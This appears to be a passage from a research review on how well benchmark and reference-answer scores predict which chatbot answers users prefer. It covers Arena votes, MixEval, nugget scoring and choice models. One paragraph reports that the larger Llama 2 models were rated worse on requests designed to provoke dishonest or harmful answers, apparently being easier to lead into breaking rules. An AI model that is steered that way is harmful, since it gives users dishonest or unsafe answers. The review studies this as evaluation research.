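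### Why the search studies disagreed

People can make up for a poor search engine. Smith and Kantor had 36 people search with Google, but for some of them the system secretly skipped the top results and began at around the 300th. Those people changed the way they searched and found as many good sources as everyone else. Chatbot users can also compensate, by asking again. An experiment that measures only task success can therefore miss a difference in quality. Someone comparing two lists side by side can't compensate, so the difference shows up in their choice. But Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that a preference doesn't show whether searchers would have been more satisfied or more successful with the list they preferred.

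The size of the score gap between systems matters too. Al-Maskari and colleagues chose the best and worst of three search engines for each of 56 topics, then had 56 people search those topics. Average precision was 0.20 for the good engine and 0.05 for the bad one. With the good engine, people saved 3.4 relevant documents per topic instead of 2.2, sent fewer queries, and rated their satisfaction at 2.34 instead of 2.04 on a four-point scale. But when the topics were split into four groups by gap size, the difference in documents saved was no longer significant in the group with the smallest relative gap, about 30%. The engines in the 2001 question-answering study also differed by 30%, so its result is roughly what we would expect even if the score does predict success.

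Satisfaction followed average precision less consistently. In the fourteen topics with the largest absolute gap, average precision rose from 0.05 to 0.47, but satisfaction rose only from 2.21 to 2.35, which was not significant. Al-Maskari and colleagues suggest that satisfaction is noisy and hard to predict.

Turpin and Scholer's lists differed greatly in MAP, so a small gap does not explain the 2006 result. More likely, MAP did not measure what their task required. Suppose a topic has two relevant documents. One engine ranks them first and hundredth, for an average precision of 0.51, and another ranks them second and third, for 0.58. The second engine has the higher score, but someone who needs only one document finds it sooner with the first engine.

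*The Psychophysics of Search* (Scholer, 2012) describes a follow-up that used a better-matched measure. The researchers varied only the quality of the top result and asked 37 people to find one useful document. The median time fell from 90 seconds with an irrelevant top result to 81 seconds with a relevant one and 71 seconds with a highly relevant one. All of these differences were statistically significant except the one between irrelevant and relevant. Scholer also notes that users and assessors may disagree about what counts as relevant. A better top result saved only about three seconds for people who accepted documents that the assessors had rejected, compared with 15 or 16 seconds for the others.

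The 2010 study also differs from the earlier ones in its unit of comparison. Its 65% is the agreement on results for a single search, so it is closer to answer-level than to system-level agreement. Averaging over many searches might give a higher figure for whole engines. The search studies are therefore compatible. Scores predict what people choose better than what they achieve, and they do so best when the systems differ clearly and the score fits the task.

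### Benchmark scores and preferences for four chatbots

Some of the strongest evidence for using reference scores as a proxy for people's preferences among chatbots comes from Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues' *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (2025). They ran four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model on 160 benchmarks (standard tests), most of which used reference answers. The versions had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

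The researchers also paid 2,104 people to compare each Llama model's responses with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. The requests, such as "How do I make minestrone soup?", were meant to resemble ordinary use. At least three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale, and the average rating measured how well the model did against GPT-3.5.

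Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these ratings. The most strongly correlated included parts of MMLU, such as its questions on nutrition and human aging, and the trivia question set TriviaQA. The second-ranked benchmark tested whether a model would follow an instruction that went against its habits, which users plausibly care about. The pattern was similar with Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations.

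However, ratings for language assistance, such as making a blunt sentence friendlier, were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. Ratings for open question answering were too, which surprised the researchers because some of the benchmarks consist of such questions. Perhaps all four models could answer the easier questions, which would leave the annotators to choose on other grounds.

But when requests concerned safety or tried to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, the models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into breaking the rules, or that the safety tests may be poor. Either way, a developer who chose among these four models by general benchmark scores would probably have chosen one of the worst for safety.

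The main weakness is that four models are too few for a precise estimate, as the previous section showed. The 160 benchmarks don't make up for this, because they are not independent tests of the claim. The models came from one family and differed mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate.

The same limit affects the study's more elaborate analyses. Correlations across four models can never contain more than three underlying patterns. Once the average is subtracted from four scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so only three are free to vary. The researchers found that three patterns accounted for their whole table of correlations between 160 benchmarks and 55 categories of human rating. They read this as a sign of several distinct abilities, but three patterns would account for any such table built from four models.

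Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were mostly close, which suggests that a developer could estimate how people would rate another size of the same model. The result is much weaker evidence that the formula could predict ratings for another company's model, and the researchers warn against overinterpreting it.

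### Matching benchmark questions to real requests

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, tested many more models from many more companies. They aimed to keep the reference answers of existing benchmarks but choose questions on topics similar to those people actually ask about.

They began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained an LLM to find questions and requests that people had written there. It found about two million. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, removed the false finds and kept the requests that involved only text. Ni and colleagues then matched each request to a question from a pool of 18 existing benchmarks. To do this, a program converts every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. For each web request *q*, it selects the benchmark question *b* with the highest similarity *S*:

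$$f(q)=\underset{b\,\in\,\text{pool}}{\arg\max}\;S(q,b)$$

The program matches each real web request to the most similar question in a pool of existing questions, skipping those that come with very long passages. If someone had asked which city One Direction come from, the closest match might be a trivia question about where another band was formed. The model being tested would answer the trivia question, and the grader would use that question's existing reference answer, so nobody has to write one for the original request. Because every question in the pool has a checkable answer, the test copies the topics of real requests but not their form. It has nothing like a request for help with a difficult letter.

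The result is a set of 4,000 questions, with TriviaQA and MMLU supplying about half. Its ranking of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's. A harder subset of 1,000 questions, MixEval-Hard, reached 0.96. To measure difficulty, the researchers added up the overall accuracy of every model that got a question wrong:

$$\xi_i=\sum_{j\text{ wrong on }i}\mu_j$$

Here μ*ⱼ* is the share of all questions that model *j* answered correctly. A question that strong models miss therefore counts as harder than one that only weak models miss. The researchers favoured questions with a high ξ but rejected choices that would have changed the mix of topics too much.

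A comparison with simpler mixtures suggests that the matching itself matters. Ni and colleagues built another test that drew on the benchmarks in the same proportions as the matched test but chose the questions at random. Its correlation with Arena was much lower, and barely higher than that of a test with equal numbers of questions from every benchmark. For each of the ten main benchmarks, the matched questions also agreed with Arena better than the full benchmark did.

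None of these steps used Arena votes, so the researchers did not reach 0.96 by fitting the test to the votes it was meant to predict. A separate method does reweight benchmark questions to fit human judgments. Arena's visitors don't perfectly represent users in general. Ni and colleagues found that they ask more technical questions than people on the wider web.

### Single benchmarks and satisfied customers

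Individual benchmarks often do much worse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, compared several with Chatbot Arena's English-language ratings for nine well-known models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. These are the Spearman correlations for the tests with fixed answers:

| Test | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam-style questions in 57 subjects | 0.56 |
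| GPQA, 448 graduate-level science questions | 0.37 |
| OpenLLM Leaderboard, the average of six tests | −0.15 |

Three tests that used an LLM judge to rate open-ended answers reached 0.82 to 0.86 in the same comparison. The rival method that Zhao and colleagues were presenting, in which LLMs debate each other and a committee of LLMs picks the winner, reached 0.92.

With nine models, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.89, which is too wide to show that MMLU predicts preferences better than GPQA, or even that it predicts them. The two benchmarks' correlations may also be based on different sets of models. Without ties, a Spearman correlation over nine models has to be a multiple of 1/60, and the published MMLU figure of 0.5636 is not, so the researchers probably had MMLU scores for a different number of models.

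MMLU's result here is modest, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found strong correlations for parts of the same test. The results most likely differ because their four models had similar training and differed in size, while these nine came from different companies. Two companies can train equally knowledgeable models to answer in very different ways, which MMLU does not measure.

In one survey, users' ratings of chat assistants seem to diverge even further from benchmark results. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people in late 2025 to rate every assistant they had used in the past six months on a five-point scale. Claude averaged 3.80, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek each averaged 3.78. The researchers describe the three as statistically indistinguishable, despite large differences in funding and benchmark performance.

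That result is weaker than it sounds because only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek. The margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.4 points, while the gap between Claude and the lowest-rated assistant, Llama, was 0.85. The study could easily have missed a real difference of a third of a point among the top three. Awan and colleagues also recruited mainly through technology forums and did not correlate satisfaction with any benchmark scores.

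The ratings also differ from Arena votes because these respondents rated whole products they had chosen to use, including the interface, price and usage limits, rather than single answers. Expectations seem to matter a great deal. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had come to it after another assistant rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is larger than any gap between products in the survey, and a benchmark score for ChatGPT can't account for it because the score would be the same for both groups.

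Overall satisfaction can also hide differences on particular tasks. For technical and analytical work, respondents rated Claude at 4.00 and Google's Gemini at 3.19, a significant difference. A benchmark of technical questions might predict that gap but not overall satisfaction. The fault would then be in how a developer used the benchmark, not in the benchmark.

### What makes the rankings agree

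A wide range of ability among the models accounts for a good part of the high correlations. In May 2024, the models in Ni and colleagues' comparison had Arena ratings from 927 to 1287. Voters would choose the best of them over the worst about 89% of the time. Among models of similar quality the correlation should be lower, because of the restriction of range described in the previous section. The published scores make it possible to repeat the calculation for only the models at the top:

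| Models included | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All rated models, as reported | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Ten highest rated in Arena | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Five highest rated in Arena | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The last two rows use Arena ratings from a few weeks later than the first, and a correlation over five models is very uncertain. Arena's own order is also uncertain at the top, where voters would prefer the first model to the fifth only about 57% of the time. But buyers of a leading model have to choose among these models, and MixEval's headline figure of 0.93 is little help in making that choice. The search studies found the same thing when the gap between engines was small.

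The table also shows a ceiling effect. The top three models on the full MixEval scored 88.8%, 88.1% and 87.9%, a spread of about 36 questions in 4,000. Each score has a standard error of about half a point from the random selection of questions, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. Harder questions can reveal some of the differences that the ceiling hides. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large both scored 84.2% on the full test, although voters would choose Gemini about 64% of the time. On MixEval-Hard, Gemini led by 58.7% to 50.3%.

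A ceiling also weakens the link in another way, because correctness stops deciding the vote. The previous section's example of systems A and B is one case of a general formula. If *q* is the chance that users pick the only right answer, and A and B are correct on shares *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ of requests, then A's share of the votes is

$$W_A=\frac{1}{2}+\left(q-\frac{1}{2}\right)(p_A-p_B)$$

In that example, with *q* at 0.7 and a ten-point lead in accuracy, A won 52% of the votes. If the systems are instead right 99% and 98% of the time, A wins only 50.2%, and it would take about 250,000 votes for that lead to reach two standard errors. A small preference for B's style is then enough to reverse the order. When both answers are right or both are wrong, users would have to choose B 53.2% of the time to cancel A's lead in the first case, but only 50.2% in the second.

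This could explain why leading assistants satisfy their users about equally while their scores on difficult benchmarks differ. If most everyday requests are easy for all of them, a benchmark of hard science questions measures a difference that few users encounter. For the same reason, the correlations from these studies may not hold for newer models. The chatbots that Schaeffer, Ni, Zhao and their colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the more requests models get right, the less often users can choose between them based on correctness.

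Finally, the test questions have to resemble what users ask. Ni and colleagues compared existing benchmarks with Arena and found correlations above 0.5 for ten of 13 general tests but only one of eight specialized ones. MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, had a correlation of 0.28 with Arena and 0.83 with another programming test. It seems to measure programming consistently, but programming is only part of what Arena's voters care about.

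However, a benchmark whose topics resemble real use does not always rank systems as users do. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions taken from Google searches, yet its correlation with Arena was only 0.37. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reached 0.78, even though few people ask a chatbot for anything like them. A plausible explanation is that multi-step problem solving separated strong models from weak ones at the time, and that the strong models were also better at what users did ask for. A benchmark like GSM8K predicts preferences only as long as problem solving and the abilities users care about improve together.

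Two models can score about the same on a broad, difficult and well-matched test even when users clearly prefer one of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku both scored 79.7% on MixEval, and they scored 43.0% and 42.8% on MixEval-Hard. Yet Haiku's Arena rating was 76 points higher, so voters would choose it over GPT-3.5 Turbo about 61% of the time. Voters evidently liked something in Haiku's answers that neither test measured. Neither the spread of ability nor a ceiling on scores explains the gap, since the two models also scored about the same on the harder questions.

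## Can a reference score tell which of two answers a user will prefer?

A team that uses a score to choose between two drafts of the same answer can't rely on averaging to cancel out errors, as it can when it compares whole systems. Few studies test how often the higher-scoring answer is also the one the user chooses. Three recent studies come close to testing this, using about 5,000 votes on AI search tools, 128,000 votes on chatbots, and 6,600 ratings of the summaries a search engine shows above its results.

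In all three studies, people judged answers to requests they had written themselves. This makes the judgments realistic, but it also means nobody had written a reference answer in advance. Each team had an LLM score the answers without a curated reference, so the results only approximate what a reference-answer check would achieve.

### Counting facts in search answers

Search Arena is a part of the Chatbot Arena site where competing models can search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that only 19.3% of the requests there were simple factual lookups. The rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations or analysis.

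Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, applied nugget recall to 5,103 comparisons from the site. They left out longer conversations, because one vote on a whole conversation doesn't show which reply the user liked. For each comparison, GPT-4.1 read the request, passages from the web pages the two models had used, and both answers. It then listed an average of about 12.5 nuggets and marked how far each answer supported each one. The score counted minor nuggets as well as vital ones and gave credit for partial support.

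The researchers treated a gap of up to 0.07 between the two scores as a tie. They chose that cut-off because, when users had voted for a tie, it split the score-based results most evenly between A, B and a tie.

Users picked a winner in 3,475 comparisons. The score matched their choice 54.7% of the time when they chose answer A and 52.5% of the time when they chose answer B. These rates are not equivalent to a coin toss, because the score could also produce a tie, as it did in nearly a quarter of these comparisons. It favoured the answer that the user had rejected in 817 of them. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 to act as an ordinary LLM judge and pick the better answer.

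| Comparisons in which the user picked a winner | Nugget score | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the user | 1,862 | 2,298 |
| Opposite choice (inversion) | 817 | 1,102 |
| Tie | 796 | 75 |
| Agreement when both picked a side | 70% | 68% |
| Agreement if a coin toss settles each tie | 65% | 67% |

The judge made more inversions than the nugget score mainly because it hardly ever called a tie. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues count the nugget score's fewer inversions as an advantage, but a team that has to show the user one of two drafts gains nothing from a tie, and the judge did slightly better for that purpose. The nugget score's advantage is that developers can use its list of missing facts to see what to fix.

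The researchers' statistical test points to the same limit. They compared the distributions of score gaps among votes for A, votes for B, and ties. No two of the cumulative distributions were more than 0.313 apart at any point. Since A and B won about equally often, even the best cut-off on the score gap would pick the winner at most (1 + 0.313)/2 of the time, or 66%. The test's *p*-value was below 10⁻²³, which shows that score gaps and votes are linked, but with thousands of votes even a weak link can produce a *p*-value that small.

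*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found agreement of about two thirds. People uploaded their own data, received two complete analyses from unnamed models, and voted for one. Three LLM judges, all much newer than GPT-4.1, matched 66% to 67% of the votes on 500 pairs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result provides no evidence that better judges have solved the problem. The voters probably account for part of the disagreement, since experts who reviewed 100 Search Arena votes agreed with only 68% of the decisive ones.

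Inversions were somewhat more common for vague requests. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the requests into eight types, with some requests belonging to more than one:

| Type of request | Inversions | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 19% | 196 |
| Resting on an assumption | 18% | 28 |
| Many-sided | 18% | 299 |
| Incomplete | 16% | 631 |
| Subjective | 15% | 601 |
| Needing a lot of knowledge | 15% | 1,142 |
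| Needing a lot of reasoning | 14% | 288 |
| Harmful | 9% | 92 |

These percentages look low because they are shares of all comparisons, including those where users voted for a tie or rejected both answers. Among votes that picked a winner, the overall inversion rate was 24%.

One ambiguous request was just the word "Potatoes". One answer covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other covered varieties and cooking methods. The first answer had the higher nugget score, but the user chose the second. No list of facts could have shown which answer the user would prefer, because the user hadn't said which facts they wanted.

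The explanation is plausible, but the differences in the table are small. The gap between ambiguous requests and those needing a lot of reasoning is well within the margin of error, and the 18% for requests that rest on an assumption comes from about five inversions. The score matched users' choices best on requests that need a lot of knowledge, the kind reference-answer checks mostly use, with 58.8% agreement when A won and 55.7% when B won.

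The rates also varied by language, from 13% in French to 20% in German. Users voted for a tie less often on German requests than on requests in the other main languages, which left more decisive votes that the score could mispredict. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4.1 handles German facts worse.

The lack of a curated reference matters most because false claims could become nuggets. When the researchers withheld the web pages and let GPT-4.1 write nuggets from the two answers alone, agreement with users hardly changed (54.8% and 52.4%). So the score may mostly measure how many of the points raised in either answer each one covers, whether or not those points are true. If one answer says that One Direction come from London and the other says Manchester, "the group comes from Manchester" could become a nugget unless GPT-4.1 recognizes the mistake. A curated reference would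 keep such errors out, but it might predict votes less well if users reward answers for seeming complete. In the *DSArena* study, voters who gave reasons cited completeness in 61% of cases and accuracy in 49%.

### What accuracy is worth to a voter

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) separates the effect of accuracy from that of length and style. It uses 128,317 Arena votes, cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025, on answers from 105 models to English-language requests. An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy alone, using only the request and the answer, without a reference. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct, a 6 or 7 allows for a minor error, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or invented.

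In the raw votes, the link between accuracy and preference is weak. When the two answers had different scores, the higher-scoring one won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The figure rose to 64% when the scores fell into different bands (0 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10). These figures imply that when the scores differed but fell in the same band, the higher-scoring answer won only about 52% of the time. In nearly 40% of the comparisons where the user didn't reject both answers, the scores were equal, so they couldn't predict which answer the user would prefer.

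Raw figures can mislead, because accurate answers may also be longer or better laid out. The researchers therefore fitted a choice model, a tool that economists use to work out what buyers value from what they buy. In simplified form, the value of an answer to a user is

$$V=\text{style}+\text{model}-\beta\,L(s)$$

The style term covers thirteen features, such as length, tables, emoji and links, each multiplied by the user's taste for it. The model term covers anything else that makes one model's answers more popular than another's. *L*(*s*) is the value an answer loses by scoring *s* instead of 10, and β, which averages 1, is the weight the user gives to accuracy. Tastes can also depend on the kind of request.

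The user can choose A, choose B or reject both, and rejecting both has a value of its own, *V*₀. The probability of choosing A is

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}+e^{V_0}}$$

A computer then searches for the values that best fit the votes. For users who don't reject both answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, with the values of two answers in place of the strengths of two systems. For example, a score of 7 lowers an answer's value by 0.29, so a user with average tastes would choose a perfect answer over an otherwise identical one that scores 7 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.29)), or 57%.

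The same calculation for other scores shows how the penalty grows:

| Score of the weaker answer | Value lost, *L*(*s*) | Chance that the user picks the perfect answer | Share of all answers with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% | 3% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% | 3% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% | 4% |

Users would prefer an answer that scores 7 over one that scores 3 in 73% of cases. Accuracy affected votes more than anything else in the model, but most of that effect came from the bottom of the scale.

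Among high-scoring answers, length mattered more than the reference score. A response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time, while a perfect answer beats one that scores 7 57% of the time. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, and judging by the spread in their data, one standard deviation longer means roughly three times as long.

One of the paper's examples helps explain why users prefer answers with middling scores only slightly less often. Someone asked when China's college entrance examination takes place. The answer gave the correct dates for 2023 and 2024, June 7 and 8, but wrongly described them as the last weekend of June. The judge gave it a 5. A student might not notice the mistake, or might not care, because the dates were right.

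The curve's reliability depends on the judge. Fradkin and colleagues had a second LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, score both answers in 1,400 comparisons. The two judges put an answer in the same band 81% of the time, with a κ of 0.60. Opus agreed with the first judge on 91% of the answers the first judge had put in the top band, but on only 46% of those in the middle band. The judges agreed on which answer was better, or that the two were tied, in only 58% of comparisons. When both judges scored one answer higher than the other, they agreed on which was better 84% of the time.

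Random errors in a score usually make its effect look smaller than it is. If answers scored 10 and 7 are often equally accurate, users have little reason to prefer the 10. Accuracy near the top of the scale may therefore matter more to users than the 57% suggests, and a check against good reference answers might predict votes better, at least on factual questions. But many requests to Arena have no reference answer. About 19% asked for help with writing, and when a creative request had nothing to verify, the judge scored consistency and instruction-following instead.

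### Users with different tastes

The choice model also estimates how widely tastes vary, and its best-known figure is that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. The researchers could estimate this without following anyone over time, because differences in taste affect how votes divide. When two answers differ only in accuracy, a hopeless one would get almost no votes against a perfect one if everyone cared about accuracy, but about 8% if 16% of users ignored it and chose at random.

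That 16% depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. When Fradkin and colleagues dropped the assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly preferred inaccuracy fitted the data equally well. A model with three groups of users fitted better than either. In that model, 35% of users gave accuracy almost no weight, 48% gave it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% gave it more than five times the average. That last group would account for roughly 90% of all the weight on accuracy.

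The model also treats every vote as if it came from a different person. It can't be used to distinguish a user who never cares about accuracy from one who didn't care on that occasion, and someone who clicks at random would look much the same. The 16% figure might therefore be closer to a share of votes than a share of users.

Accuracy had less effect on users' choices for requests where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. When that tendency is one standard deviation stronger, the chance that a user picks an answer with a perfect score over one that scores 7 drops from 57% to 54%.

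Tastes in style vary even more. Adding a table to an otherwise identical answer raises its chance of winning to 54% for a user with average tastes, but 42% of users prefer the answer without one. About 46% dislike emoji, and 9% prefer shorter answers. Gârbacea and colleagues also found that the topics and writing style of a person's requests help to predict which models that person will prefer. A reference-answer check gives two versions of an answer the same score if they contain the same facts, so it can't predict these style preferences. Rewarding tables because most people like them would still give the wrong prediction for the 42% of users who prefer answers without them.

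To measure how much these differences matter, Fradkin and colleagues simulated routing, or choosing which model answers each request. They collected ten models' answers to 4,916 requests and created 1,000 simulated users with tastes drawn from the estimated range. The baseline always showed the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average value to users. The last column gives the chosen models' average score on a benchmark index that combines seven tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

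| How the system picks an answer | Wins against the baseline | Benchmark index |
|---|---|---|
| Always Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 70 |
| Best of ten models for the average user | 54% | 68 |
| Best of ten models for this user | 65% | 63 |

Users were better off when the system often gave them answers from models with lower benchmark scores. No single model suited everyone. Gemini was the best choice for only 29% of user-request pairs, and eight of the ten models together were best for more than half.

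Nobody voted on the routed answers, though. The simulation used the estimated tastes both to choose each simulated user's answer and to score how much that user liked it, so any error in the estimates would inflate the gain. It also assumes that a person's tastes stay the same from one request to the next.

Part of the gain comes from having ten answers to choose from, rather than from differences between models. When the researchers replaced the ten models with ten attempts by Gemini at the same request, picking the best attempt for each user still won 61% of the time. To reach 65%, a service would also have to generate all ten answers and know the user's tastes. If it had to choose a model before seeing any answers, and had learned the user's tastes from 40 earlier choices, it would win only 54% of the time.

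Giving Gemini written instructions about a user's tastes, such as "Keep the answer short and to the point", did at least as well as routing, with a 68% win rate in the simulation. Nearly all of that gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and little came from changes in accuracy. Links alone made up 42% of it, and the model fitted to votes gives a link the same value whether or not it works. A developer who used only a reference-answer check would probably see no improvement from adding the instructions. A model fitted to votes can't show whether users would really benefit from them.

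Someone who knows only which model wrote each of two answers knows little about which answer is more accurate, and less about which one a user will choose. Models with better benchmark results tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.66 between a model's benchmark index and its mean accuracy score. But differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the other 91% was between answers from the same model.

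### Satisfaction with AI overviews

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied ratings of single answers rather than choices between two. Users of a commercial search engine rated its AI overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary results, on a five-point scale. The researchers collected 6,589 rated queries from about 5,400 users and tested automated scores on 1,318 of them. They also had 31 people carry out set search tasks in a laboratory and rate 554 overviews.

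With no reference answers to compare against, they had to leave out measures that need one, including RAGChecker. An LLM judged correctness from the query and the overview alone. Other measures checked faithfulness, meaning whether the overview's statements follow from the documents behind it, and answer relevance, meaning whether it addresses the query. These are the Pearson correlations with users' ratings:

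| Automated score | Search engine | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, four versions | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Correctness | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Answer relevance, three versions | 0.23 to 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Best score from the query and overview alone | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Overview plus user behaviour | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Faithfulness barely predicted satisfaction, but this doesn't mean users are happy with invented claims. An overview can repeat its sources perfectly and still fail to answer the question, and most users never compare it with the sources. If most of the overviews were faithful, faithfulness would also have varied too little to explain much of the difference in ratings.

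Correctness predicted users' preferences better on the search engine than in the laboratory, possibly because the people in the laboratory had not chosen their tasks and had less at stake if an answer was wrong. The laboratory test also had only ten tasks, so its overviews may have differed less in correctness. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but a developer who had run only the laboratory test would have concluded that correctness hardly matters.

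*LLM-Rubric* (2025) reports a similar earlier result for conversations, where the percentage of factually correct sentences was not a good indicator of overall satisfaction. It predicted satisfaction no better than asking an LLM directly how satisfied the user was, and the LLM's answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's ratings.

To compare correlations like these with the voting studies, we can convert them into a chance of picking the better-rated of two answers. If scores and ratings both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of *r*, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen answers also has the higher rating with probability

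$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.29 converts to a 59% chance that the higher-scoring answer is the one users prefer, close to the 58% in the raw Arena votes. On the search engine, faithfulness gives at most 53%, and the top correlation of 0.46 gives 65%. The conversion is rough because five-point ratings often tie and each overview answered a different query. Still, it suggests that the correctness score for overviews and the accuracy score for chatbots are about equally informative about what users think.

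The highest correlation came from a system that also used data on what the user did after the overview appeared. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM a record of how long the overview was on screen, which ordinary results the user looked at or opened, and whether the user searched again. They had the LLM state what each action implied about the overview before predicting the rating. That first step matters because a user who spends a long time on an ordinary result may be looking for something the overview left out or following up an idea it suggested.

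In one case, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", spent 42.6 seconds on the overview and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". One version of the system inferred from the long viewing time that the overview was comprehensive, and from the second search that it had missed what the user wanted. The full system inferred that the overview was too long but that the user had adopted its suggested layout. The user had ticked "Too Verbose" as a reason for dissatisfaction and left "Not What I Wanted" unticked. However, the full system was far from reliable, identifying at least one of the user's stated reasons in only half of the test cases.

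The rise from 0.37 to 0.46 isn't all due to behaviour, because the researchers trained the best system on thousands of rated queries, while the scores based on the overview alone had no such training. In a fairer comparison, they gave the same untrained LLM different information. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with ratings when it saw the overview but not the behaviour, 0.36 when it saw the behaviour but not the overview, and 0.41 when it saw both. User behaviour was therefore about as informative as the answer itself. But a team can collect behaviour only after showing people the answer, so it can't use this method to choose between two drafts beforehand.

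### Minor errors and serious ones

Accuracy is only weakly linked to preference overall, but the link is strong at the bottom of the scale. In the Arena votes, an answer loses about 0.1 units of value per point as its score falls from 10 to 7, about 0.25 per point from 7 to 3, and about 0.8 per point from 3 to 1. The points are not equal steps, but the judge's instructions define them clearly enough to interpret the pattern. Users mostly tolerate a minor error but strongly mark down an answer that is basically wrong.

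Serious failures are too rare to decide most votes. About 15% of the Arena answers scored 3 or lower. If failures were independent, neither answer would score that low in about 72% of pairs, and the true share is probably higher because models tend to fail on the same hard requests. In those pairs, accuracy can have only a small effect on which answer wins, and much of the remaining variation comes from length, layout and personal taste.

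In 37 pairs of reports from *DSArena*, the LLM judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 pairs (40.5%). With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%, and the judges assessed correctness without a reference answer. The result still fits the Arena estimates if most of the less correct reports had flaws that were hard to see rather than obvious failures. In one case, the judges preferred a report partly because it distinguished a non-significant result from evidence that two things are equal, a distinction many users would miss.

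The other two studies are compatible with this pattern but don't test it. Wang and colleagues report a single correlation of 0.29 for all overviews, good and bad. That is about what one would expect if accuracy matters mainly among the bad overviews and most overviews are acceptable. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also did not group their comparisons by answer quality, and they excluded the 11.4% in which users rejected both answers.

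An accuracy score might be most useful for predicting those rejections. Low scores for both answers could predict that a user will accept neither, even though they don't show which one is better. Fradkin and colleagues treat rejection as a third choice, and about 15% of the votes in their data were rejections. Their model lets the value of rejecting vary with the request but not over time, although Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters became more likely to reject the same models. The cut-off for an acceptable answer may therefore need to rise as users get used to better ones.

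When a team chooses between two drafts, where the scores fall on the scale matters more than the size of the gap between them. Suppose the drafts are otherwise identical and the team always shows the higher-scoring one. If they score 10 and 9, an average user will agree with the choice 53% of the time, so the team could just as well pick the draft that is easier to read. If they score 7 and 3, the user will agree 73% of the time, and the team would usually be wrong to show the lower-scoring draft because it has a neater table.

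## What do users want that a reference answer does not record?

Reference scores differ from users' choices partly because the tests have faults, which their makers could fix, and partly because users want things that are hard to write down in advance and don't all want the same things.

### Questions that users don't ask

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared 6,070 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a test that LLMs wrote from textbooks. They used an LLM to label every question by topic, by what the person wanted and by the form of answer they would expect.

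About 60% of the test questions involved looking up facts, compared with roughly 20% of the real questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. They mostly needed a paragraph or a list, while the test mostly required a single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice letter. Atmospheric science's share of the test was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of the real questions, and the test hardly covered climate policy or the energy transition. The other differences remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so the choice of topics doesn't explain them. The study covers one subject and one test, but the real questions came from three separate sources with nearly the same mix of topics.

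A mismatch of this kind can change which system comes first. Suppose that a share *wₖ* of the test questions and a share *uₖ* of real requests are of kind *k*, and that systems A and B succeed on shares *aₖ* and *bₖ* of that kind. Then A's lead is

$$\text{on the test: }\sum_k w_k(a_k-b_k),\qquad \text{for users: }\sum_k u_k(a_k-b_k)$$

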